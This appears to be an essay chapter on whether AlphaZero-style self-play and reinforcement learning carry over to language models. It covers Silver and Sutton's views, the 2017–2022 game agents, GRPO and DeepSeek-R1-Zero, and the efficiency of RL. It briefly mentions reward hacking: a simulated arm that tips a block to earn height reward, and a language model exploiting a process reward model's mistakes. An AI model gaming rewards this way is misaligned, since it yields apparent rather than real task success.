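People who accept the lesson of AlphaZero disagree about whether language models are the right systems to apply it to. In the essay, Silver and Sutton say that the transition may already have begun with language models. Their main example is the theorem prover AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. They also cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that a language model developed problem-solving strategies when its training rewarded success instead of showing it how to solve problems. In both cases, the system first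 imitated people and then practiced, as the first AlphaGo did. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used the AlphaGo analogy in the same way in 2024, as a reason to expect rapid progress from language models and short timelines.

Sutton is more doubtful about language models than the 2025 essay he co-wrote. In Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast interview, he calls them an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, but puts that skill at only "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". His main complaint is that their weights (parameters) never change once the models are in use. A model may remember a user's preferences because a program puts them into its input text, but for Sutton that isn't enough, though it could be by the essay's broad definition.

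The obstacle to continual learning is catastrophic forgetting, in which updating a whole network on one new example damages what the network had learned before. Sutton thinks this can be fixed. He wants each weight to have its own learned step size, so that most weights barely move when a new example comes in. He also wants training to keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that the network started with. Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab, says in the Sequoia interview that such methods could work for language models, but that developers would have to train a new model with them from scratch. Javed accepts pretraining but thinks learning should continue after it.

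Both men also reject synthetic data as a way around the shortage of human text. According to their "big world hypothesis", the world is so much more complex than any agent that every simulation of it leaves out almost everything, and people have to decide what to put in. Their interviewer, Sonya Huang, objects that several self-driving car companies trained their systems mainly in simulation, with good results. Javed answers that engineers kept repairing those simulators whenever they didn't match the road, and asks why the agent shouldn't learn and repair its own model. This difficulty didn't arise in Go because a computer can simulate the game exactly, whereas it can only approximate a patient or a factory.

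Sutton draws the same line between games and the rest of the world. He says that AlphaGo and formal mathematics work because we know the model. The rules of Go specify what each move does, and Lean, a program that checks proofs, computes what each step of a proof leads to. He then claims that nobody has yet built a system that learns such a model and plans with it. MuZero, which Silver helped create, looks like a clear counterexample, but Javed immediately narrows the claim to systems that discover their own abstractions, such as "take a flight to another city", instead of predicting the next second. The narrower claim is more plausible because MuZero's learned model predicted one step at a time, without such longer-range abstractions.

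Silver has moved furthest from language models. He left Google DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that was formed in November 2025 and made him a director in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Tech.eu's *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round* (2026) reported in April that the company said it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge and skills without relying on human data. Sequoia's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by one of the investors, states that the agent will learn without pretraining or imitation. It is to learn everything from elementary movement to intellectual breakthroughs in "a world built to teach it". AlphaZero's self-play is the main model for the project, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026), a profile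 in the Brazilian business press.

Silver's reason is the ceiling described in the 2025 essay. Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver* relays a WIRED interview in which he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. But without human data, getting started becomes difficult again, because an agent that acts at random will not stumble on a scientific discovery. Much therefore depends on whether the environment the agent learns from offers easier successes first. If people design that environment, Sutton and Javed's objection to simulators also applies to it.

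Ineffable has the resources for a serious attempt. In June 2026 it announced a deal to run Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips on Google's cloud (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In September it added six "cofounders", four of them from Google DeepMind. Three of those four had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). The company's backing and hires show that investors and experienced researchers take the idea seriously, but they aren't evidence that it works outside games.

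People often cite the essay to support the view that language models will soon be superhuman, but both authors now work on something other than language models. AlphaZero learned without human examples, which also makes it a better precedent for Silver's plan than for language models.

### Views on timing

Sutton and Javed come closest to giving dates. They hope to have much better continual learning within "the next couple years". Their long-term target is a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Javed says in the Sequoia interview that this is impossible with current technology but could be possible in five to ten years with the right algorithms. Sutton supports him by calculating that if computers become twice as efficient every 18 months, they will be about 100 times as efficient in ten years, so a system that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20. Over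 five years, the same rate gives only a factor of ten. The calculation also assumes that 2,000 watts would be enough today, and it covers only hardware. It is harder to say whether the algorithms will be ready in time, and Sutton claims only "a vision and inklings". He was also talking to potential investors, which is a reason to treat his optimism with some caution.

Others agree with Silver that language models are missing something, but don't fully share his position. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left to found Core Automation. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Tworek considers continual learning one of the last missing pieces. His doubts are notable because he worked on the kind of RL that the analogy relies on. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, is looking for approaches beyond language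 models at his company, Safe Superintelligence.

The Decoder notes, however, that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at Google DeepMind, still expect language models to advance much further. Adam Brown of DeepMind defended that position in a discussion with Yann LeCun, the former head of AI research at Meta and a prominent critic of language models. In his account of 2025, Andrej Karpathy describes RL with verifiable rewards as a major new stage of training, but he is sceptical of short timelines. One can thus accept that practice improves language models and still expect progress beyond checkable tasks to be slow.

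## What was expected after AlphaZero and what came, 2017 to 2022

After AlphaGo, many people expected the same kind of learning to work outside board games before long. People published both predictions and doubts, so the years from 2017 to 2022 are a first test of the analogy. In that period, RL systems mastered far more complicated games, but people found few practical uses for RL, and the most general systems of 2022 had learned mainly by imitation.

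### Hopes for science and computer use

In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They hoped that similar techniques would help with other "structured problems", such as protein folding, saving energy and finding new materials. The protein folding problem is to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chain of amino acids. As in Go, there are far too many possibilities to try them all, but protein folding lacks the simple rules that let a computer check the result of a finished Go game.

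According to *‘It’s able to create knowledge itself’*, a Guardian report in the South China Morning Post, AlphaGo Zero was already working on protein folding, and Hassabis believed that AlphaGo's descendants would work alongside people as scientific and medical experts within a decade. The Japan Times (2017) reported only that DeepMind planned to tackle protein folding. Eleni Vasilaki, a neuroscientist quoted in Futurism, pointed out that AI still failed at things people find easy, such as walking or kicking a ball.

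OpenAI had taken a different approach to games a year earlier with *Universe* (2016), software that let an AI agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a keyboard and mouse. The first release had about a thousand environments, mostly small browser games. It also had 80 simple browser tasks, from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in these environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. It hoped to repeat the success of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which error rates had fallen from 28% to 3% in six years. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, wrote in *Issue 19* of his newsletter (2016) that competition in AI would now be about environments and computation rather than static datasets.

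Universe soon ran into problems that Go didn't have. Each game stored its score differently, so OpenAI trained a separate network to read the score off the screen. At launch, only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward function. The programs also ran in real time, with delays. RL worked on Pong and several racing games, but in some browser tasks the agent had trouble finding any successful sequence of actions. OpenAI solved those tasks by having the agent copy human demonstrations.

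### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing since 2008 about "foom", a very rapid rise in the abilities of one AI system. Hanson thought it unlikely because he believed broad ability depends on much accumulated knowledge and many specialised tools, which no single project could build faster than the rest of the economy.

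Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of that debate. The program had discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and played better as a result. It was also simpler than its predecessors and came from one laboratory instead of a market of specialised suppliers. Within about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to far surpassing them, without any AI improving its own design. Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, but replied that people had still needed centuries to learn it.

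Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was one more powerful general tool, like sorting algorithms or linear regression. Computer science had produced many such tools, and most real problems still required complicated combinations of them. He therefore saw one more tool as little evidence that a few simple ones would ever be enough for the whole economy. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improve a system's performance could change his mind.

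Yudkowsky's comparison of three days with several centuries is less striking if one counts games instead of days, because a fast simulator let AlphaGo Zero play millions. Most of the economy has no such simulator. Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and wrote that Hanson's side would have to assume that the world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker would find hard to learn, and that AI systems could not quickly absorb them from what people already know.

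Language models later gave some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. They absorbed a large part of recorded human knowledge within months, using a fairly simple architecture, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But it fits Hanson's view that they learned from human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero had not used, and that several companies had comparable models by 2022. Neither AlphaGo Zero nor these models settled the original question of whether one system could outgrow the rest of the world.

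### Irpan's objections

The most detailed criticism of deep RL (RL with large neural networks) at the time came from inside the field. Alex Irpan worked on robotics at Google Brain, then Google's other AI laboratory. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (2018), he wrote that whenever someone asked him whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and that he thought this was right at least 70% of the time.

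His first complaint was how much practice it needed. One of the best methods for Atari games took 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach the human level on the median game. Most people pick up such a game in a few minutes. Where a simulator existed, searching ahead with it often worked better than training a policy.

Rewards were also difficult to design. If an agent is rewarded only for complete success, it may succeed so rarely that it never learns. Rewarding partial progress helps, but the agent may then learn the wrong thing. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to stack a red block on a blue one and earned reward according to the height of the red block's bottom face, but it learned to tip the red block over instead.

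The results were also unreliable. Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random seed, and three of the runs failed. Agents that trained against each other often did badly against unfamiliar opponents. In a laser-tag experiment that Irpan describes, researchers trained several pairs of agents in the same way, but the skill that players learned against their own partners didn't carry over when they faced players from other pairs.

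Irpan still believed in RL and listed the conditions that made it easier:

- Experience is cheap and nearly unlimited.
- The problem has an easier version to start with.
- The agent can play against itself in a competitive game.
- The reward is clear and hard to exploit.
- If the reward has to cover partial progress, it arrives often.

Go and chess meet nearly all of these conditions but few jobs do, so success in board games was a poor guide to what RL could do elsewhere. One of the ways forward he considered plausible was to learn first by imitation and use RL only for fine-tuning, as the original AlphaGo had done.

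### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. When Irpan wrote, OpenAI's Dota program could play only a simplified one-on-one game in which both sides used the same character. Fourteen months later, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a much harder environment than Go. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the agent makes some 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Each team sees only part of the map, and the agent usually chooses among at least 8,000 possible actions.

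OpenAI Five had no tree search. Five copies of one network, with about 159 million parameters, controlled the five characters. The current version played against itself in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the other 20%. Credit assignment is very difficult when a result comes only after 20,000 decisions, so the researchers also rewarded intermediate events such as collecting resources. They chose these rewards from their own knowledge of the game and found them important for successful training. The program learned without human games, but it still depended on human judgement about what good play involves.

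The training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced a year later, took only about five times as much computation to train.

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five, which won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but excluding those, it still won about 99%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times.

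Despite all this training, OpenAI Five was useful only for Dota 2, and it could play only 17 of the game's 117 characters. It relied on fixed scripts to buy items and never learned which ones to choose. More than twenty times, engineers had to transfer the old network's skill to a new one because the publisher had changed the game's rules or the team had changed the network.

AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. DeepMind (2019) first trained it to imitate human games, after which it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of matches. It then improved through RL in a league, where agents played against many others with different strategies and counter-strategies. KataGo's self-play lacked this variety of opponents.

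DeepMind trained each agent in the final league for 44 days. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar, which had a separate main agent for each of the game's three races, ranked above 99.8% of rated human players with each race. DeepMind (2019) expected these methods to apply to "many other domains", but AlphaStar itself played only StarCraft. Its success supports the original AlphaGo recipe of imitation followed by self-play more than it supports learning from scratch.

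### A robot hand, XLand and Gato

Three other projects tried to overcome the narrowness of the game programs. In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. It used an ordinary solving program to choose which face to turn, and RL only to train the finger movements. The training took place entirely in simulation and amounted to about 13,000 years of experience. As the policy improved, the training program varied the cube's size, the friction and other conditions more widely, so that the real world would look like one more variation. This gave the hand harder problems as it learned, as self-play had done for AlphaZero.

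The policy transferred from simulation to a physical hand in the laboratory, and it worked even when the researchers tied two of the hand's fingers together. But with the most difficult scrambles it solved the cube in only about 20% of attempts, and success at this one task did not make the hand generally useful.

DeepMind built XLand (2021) to address the shortage of environments. It is a simulated three-dimensional world that can generate a huge variety of games, such as bringing one object next to another or staying out of an opponent's sight. DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 games in 4,000 different worlds and kept choosing tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for them. In the last stage of training, each agent took about 200 billion steps. The trained agents could make sensible attempts at games they had never seen, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.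 The variety of games evidently gave them broader skill, but all of the games had the same physics and similar objects, and the agents had no use outside XLand.

Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, handled a wider range of tasks. One network with about 1.2 billion parameters could play Atari games, describe pictures, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. It covered 604 tasks and reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of them. But Gato learned by imitation. For the games and other control tasks, it mostly copied recordings of RL agents that had each learned a single task by trial and error.

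### Reward is enough

In 2021, Silver, Sutton and two colleagues published "Reward is enough", a more general argument for RL. Its central hypothesis, which Sutton quotes in *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, is that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". For example, a squirrel that only wanted to avoid hunger would still need to see, move, remember where it had hidden its nuts and keep them from other squirrels. On this view, a sufficiently rich environment makes many abilities useful for a single goal, so nobody has to design or reward each ability separately.

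Sutton's slides also list objections. Many people find a single number from outside the mind too small to describe human goals, such as raising a family or saving the planet. Reward could also be enough in principle but useless for training in practice, if an agent starting from nothing would need millions of years to earn any. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much experience is needed, so slow progress between 2017 and 2022 can't refute it.

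Silver and Sutton, who helped propose the hypothesis, also interpret it broadly. In a footnote to their 2025 essay, they allow the environment to include people and the reward to include human feedback, so a language model trained on the preferences of paid raters fits too. The hypothesis is therefore compatible with nearly everything that happened in these years and of little help in predicting which approach would work.

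### Reinforcement learning outside games

When Irpan looked for practical uses of deep RL in early 2018, the best he could find were two Google projects. One reduced the power consumption of data centres, and the other, AutoML Vision, built image-recognition systems automatically. He explained when RL succeeds using earlier research on the same idea as AutoML Vision, in which an RL program proposed designs for neural networks and its reward was the accuracy each network reached after training. The program found an excellent design after 12,800 attempts, which is very few for RL. Even a one-point gain in accuracy gave it useful information, and accuracy was what the researchers wanted.

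In 2020, researchers from Google and its sister company Loon reported that an RL controller had steered high-altitude balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and outperformed Loon's previous system. Loon closed the following year because it wasn't commercially viable. In 2022, DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory used RL to control the magnets that shape the extremely hot plasma in an experimental fusion reactor. Both controllers learned in simulators and then worked on real equipment. In both cases, engineers could already simulate the system well and measure success.

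The largest scientific success of the period was AlphaFold 2, which learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had determined by experiment over several decades, rather than through self-play. As Hassabis recounts, DeepMind set out to solve protein folding after AlphaGo and succeeded in 2020. The expectation that AI would soon transform this field was right, but AlphaFold 2's success is not evidence that AlphaGo Zero's way of learning carries over to science.

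### How the predictions turned out

| Prediction | Outcome | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques like AlphaGo Zero's could help with protein folding (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) | Solved in 2020, mainly by learning from experimental data | Right about the problem, wrong about the method |
| They could reduce energy use (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) | Used in Google's data centres | Borne out on a limited scale |
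| They could find revolutionary new materials (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) | No comparable success by 2022 | Late at best |
| AlphaGo's descendants will be scientific and medical experts within a decade (Hassabis, 2017) | The decade ends in October 2027 | Still open |
| One agent will quickly master unfamiliar tasks on a computer (OpenAI, 2016) | Not by 2022. Later computer-using agents relied on language models | Late, and by another route |
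| RL may work well as a fine-tuning step after imitation (Irpan, 2018) | OpenAI trained its instruction-following models this way by 2022 | Borne out |

### Why the game agents did not become general

Silver and Sutton concede that RL agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" between simulation and reality, and write that the field largely turned away from RL and towards human data as a result. By reality they mean open-ended problems with many rewards that seem ill-defined, so the balloons and the fusion reactor don't contradict their claim, even though both were physically real.

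One explanation for the shortfall is that the agents started with no knowledge of the world. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* compares them to someone who has never played any game, learns which moves are legal but not how to win, and loses thousands of times before making progress. OpenAI had described a related problem in 2016. AlphaGo could beat nearly anyone at Go, but you couldn't explain the rules of another board game to it and expect it to play.

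Unlike the game agents, a pretrained language model can usually make a reasonable, though perhaps weak, attempt at a new game from a description. GPT-3 could already attempt translation, simple arithmetic and many other tasks from a description or a few examples. This is strong evidence that broad prior knowledge was a large part of what the game agents lacked. Universe's browser tasks also support this conclusion, since copying human demonstrations solved some of them where trial and error had failed.

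Poor sample efficiency, the need for enormous amounts of practice, came partly from starting with no prior training. OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3 used about 31,000 prompts in its RL stage, while the Atari agent needed 18 million frames for a single game. The comparison is rough because GPT-3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, and RL mostly taught it to use existing abilities in the way people preferred. Even a few thousand attempts would be too many for something as slow as a drug trial.

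Pretraining did much less to address the lack of a general reward. A model learns from it what people tend to write, but not whether a particular business plan would succeed. The reward model used to fine-tune GPT-3 only substituted predicted human preferences for a general reward. Of the explanations for the shortfall, the lack of a general reward most clearly still held after language models arrived.

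The shortage of environments is harder to assess. XLand's agents became more adaptable with more variety, so the shortage was real, but hundreds of thousands of games did not teach them about anything outside XLand. OpenAI's experience with Universe suggests that environments were often easier to collect than rewards, since it had a thousand Flash games but could score only a hundred of them. A language model can make a reasonable attempt at many more tasks than Universe's agents could, so a large collection of environments is more useful to it, if its attempts can be scored reliably.

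## What replaces tree search when a language model improves itself

Language models usually learn from practice without a tree search like AlphaZero's. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of four, the successful attempt is better than the model's average attempt, so training can use it much as AlphaZero used the moves its search selected.

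### Expert iteration and STaR

In 2017, Thomas Anthony and two colleagues at University College London developed a method for the board game Hex that closely resembles AlphaGo Zero's. They called it expert iteration, because the network learns by imitating an expert, in this case a tree search. In language models, the name usually refers to a simpler loop that replaces the search with sampling many answers and keeping the correct ones.

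An early example is the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. Their model wrote out its reasoning for each question, and they fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to right answers, then repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that would lead to it. STaR learns only by imitating its successful reasoning, so it makes no direct use of wrong attempts.

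### Group-relative policy optimisation

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also learns from failures. The standard RL method for language models at the time, PPO, trained a second large network as a value function. GRPO drops that network. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same question, and their average reward serves as the estimate. Each attempt *i* with reward r_i then gets an advantage:

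A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Training makes every token in the two correct attempts more likely and every token in the other six less likely. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a rare success counts for more.

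If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

To change the model, the training program increases the average over the group of

min(ρ_i · A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i) − β · D_KL

ρ_i is the probability of attempt *i* under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that produced it. The clip function keeps this ratio within a band around 1. With ε = 0.2, a correct attempt in the example contributes 1.1 × 1.73 = 1.90 if the update makes it 1.1 times as likely, and 2.08 if the update makes it 1.2 times as likely. Any further increase adds nothing, which limits how much a few attempts can change the model. The last term, D_KL, measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

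GRPO needs less memory than PPO because it has no value network. But it often needs many more attempts per question, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because it scores each attempt only against the others in its group. DeepSeek first used GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model it had already fine-tuned for mathematics. The model's score rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, which contains primary-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, which contains harder competition problems.

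### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is the closest parallel to AlphaZero among language models, in both name and method. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO and without any worked human solutions, because the company suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek instructed the model only to write its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following this format, regardless of how it reasoned.

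DeepSeek measured progress on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for American high-school students. The model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When it made 16 attempts at each question and gave its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. Both final scores were far above the average human contestant's. The model's answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches. It made about 5.3 million attempts in training (512 per update over 10,400 updates), slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days.

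But AlphaZero started from random play, whereas R1-Zero started from a 671-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, as the source of R1-Zero's reasoning, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released a month before o1. After RL, this model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. The model therefore didn't need examples from a reasoning model, but it still relied on mathematics that people had written.

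The starting model mattered greatly. In DeepSeek's early experiments, two smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. Their answers became longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. Qwen2-Math-7B did improve, so size was probably not the only factor. Its specialised mathematical pretraining may have helped.

Smaller models also improved more by imitating a stronger model than through RL. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 47.0% on the 2024 AIME through RL, but 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it to imitate answers from DeepSeek-R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero. DeepSeek still had to train R1 first, and it used RL to do so.

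Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or brings out those it already has. The main evidence for the second view, described in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), is that the pretrained model often catches up with the RL-trained model when both get many attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) usually saw this pattern too in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, but on one planning task RL raised the share of problems their model could solve within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

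### DeepSeek's attempt at tree search

DeepSeek also tried AlphaZero's method more directly. It had the language model divide its answers into steps, so that Monte Carlo tree search could explore different ways to continue from each step. A pretrained value model guided the search. DeepSeek then trained both models on the answers the search found, and repeated the process.

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's attempt to improve a language model with tree search failed for two main reasons. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, so DeepSeek limited how many the search could try from each step, but the search then sometimes got stuck on a mediocre line of reasoning. The search also needed a value model that could judge unfinished answers well enough to guide every step, and DeepSeek found it very difficult to train one. Search could still improve answers with a value model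 trained in advance, but DeepSeek couldn't get the search and the value model to keep improving each other as they had in AlphaGo.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models, which are trained to score each step of an answer. It is often unclear where one step ends and the next begins, or whether an intermediate step is right. The language model being trained can also learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek stresses that its failures don't show that either approach is impossible.

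### How the two loops compare

AlphaGo Zero chose among 362 options at each turn, while a language model may choose among 100,000 or more tokens. A 200-move game of Go has at most about 10^512 possible move sequences, counting illegal ones, while a 10,000-token answer has about 10^50,000. These figures exaggerate the difficulty, because a pretrained model assigns most tokens a very low probability at each step. A harder problem to solve is that many different sentences express the same idea. Unlike branches of a Go search, which begin with different moves, two branches of a search over text may differ only in wording, so much of the computation is wasted.

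An unfinished answer is also harder to assess than an unfinished game. A Go position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game (apart from the history needed for the rule against repeating positions), and a bad move stays on the board. A language model may abandon a mistaken line of reasoning a thousand tokens later and start again. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason why the final reward is so hard to predict from part of an answer. In a comparison on competition mathematics, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO. It came close to GRPO only after DeepSeek tuned it to rely on the final result instead of the value model's intermediate estimates.

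GRPO handles credit assignment crudely because it has no step-by-step estimates. AlphaGo Zero's search produced a separate training target for every position, but GRPO assigns one advantage to the whole attempt. Training therefore reinforces useless steps in a correct solution, and if a wrong solution contains nine good steps and a mistake in the tenth, it discourages all ten. Useful steps should appear more often in successes than in failures, so these errors partly average out over many attempts, but this takes a lot of data.

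The closest equivalent to AlphaZero's search now happens inside the model's answer. A reasoning model can try one approach, find that it fails and go back to try another. *DeepSeek-R1* calls this in-context search. On problems from mathematics contests held in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 used fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning on the easier ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. Overall, it solved 61.8% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote an average of 711 tokens, solved 24.7%, and choosing its most common answer out of 16 barely helped. Later steps in a long chain of reasoning can build on earlier ones, which separate attempts can't do.

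In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reasoning in chess. They pretrained small language models on human games, then taught them to write out several possible continuations, arranged like the branches of a search tree, before choosing a move. They then trained the models with RL on chess puzzles, rewarding them only if every move in the solution was right. RL substantially increased the share of puzzles the models solved on the first attempt.

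AlphaZero's search was a fixed program that kept exact counts of what it had tried and used the rules to compute each new position. A language model, by contrast, has to learn when to go back and what to try next, and it can make mistakes about its own earlier steps. DeepSeek-R1 still sometimes got stuck on a wrong line of reasoning. It solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME questions in a single attempt and 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts.

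Training may also reduce the variety that the loop depends on. AlphaGo Zero's search added noise, but GRPO doesn't, so new approaches have to come from the model's random sampling of tokens. Cheng and colleagues used a language model to classify the strategies in a model's answers before and after RL, and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

### How much one attempt teaches

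The table applies Patel's formula for the information in a pass-or-fail result, which is at most one bit and falls quickly as success becomes rarer. It also shows how often a group of 16 attempts, the number DeepSeek used, would contain no success at all:

| Chance of success | Average information per attempt | Chance that all 16 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.002% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
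| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 98% |

If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, even a problem the model solves exactly half the time yields only 0.0001 bits per token. In pretraining, the model learns something from nearly every token. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy complained that RL is like sucking supervision through a straw. A model may reason for a minute or more, and training then spreads a single result over everything it wrote, including the wrong steps.

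Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the size of the problem the same month in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. By his estimate, a model can learn between a thousandth and a millionth as much information per hour of reinforcement learning as per hour of pretraining. The problem gets worse as tasks become longer, because each result then takes more computation.

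In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models that RL needs about 10,000 times as much computation to produce the gain a model gets from using 100 times as much computation when answering. The online version, *How well does RL scale*, also compares RL with pretraining, and in it Ord calculates that an improvement similar to that between successive GPT generations would take about a million times as much RL computation.

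Such increases are possible only from a small base. According to *Predictable GRPO* (2026), R1-Zero's RL used 3.75% as much computation as its pretraining. Multiplying that by 10,000 would require 375 times the pretraining computation. Ord concludes that developers will soon have to get most further gains from longer reasoning, which requires more computation for every answer.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is little data on how RL scales. A few charts from one company are indeed a weak basis for extrapolating over a factor of a million. The information argument also doesn't by itself show that returns diminish faster in RL than in pretraining. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much computation as pretraining to learn the same thing, it would start far behind, but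 each further tenfold increase in computation could still help just as much. Returns would diminish faster only if the inefficiency grew during training, as it might when tasks get longer.

A few bits of information can still produce a large improvement. The result of a Go game also carries about one bit, and AlphaZero learned efficiently because its search used computation to produce a detailed training target for each move. Developers of language models can get more information from each attempt by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time. Some information is also more useful, and one bit about which of two methods works may help more than thousands of bits about how people phrase things.

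Karpathy's later comments show that an inefficient method can still be valuable. In an April 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he credited "dramatic strides" in programming partly to rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The other reason he gave was commercial value, which leads companies to put most of their effort into such work.

### Curves with a ceiling

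Several studies have since measured how performance changes with the amount of RL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GPU time on the question, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. They fitted their results with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

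R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after an amount of computation C, and R₀ is its starting level. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to the value for their final method, the model reaches 90% of its total gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times, so a further tenfold increase would add almost nothing.

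Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, and it closely matched the next 50,000. In a comparison with other methods, their method had a ceiling of about 61% on a held-out set of problems, so the model was levelling off well before it could solve them all.

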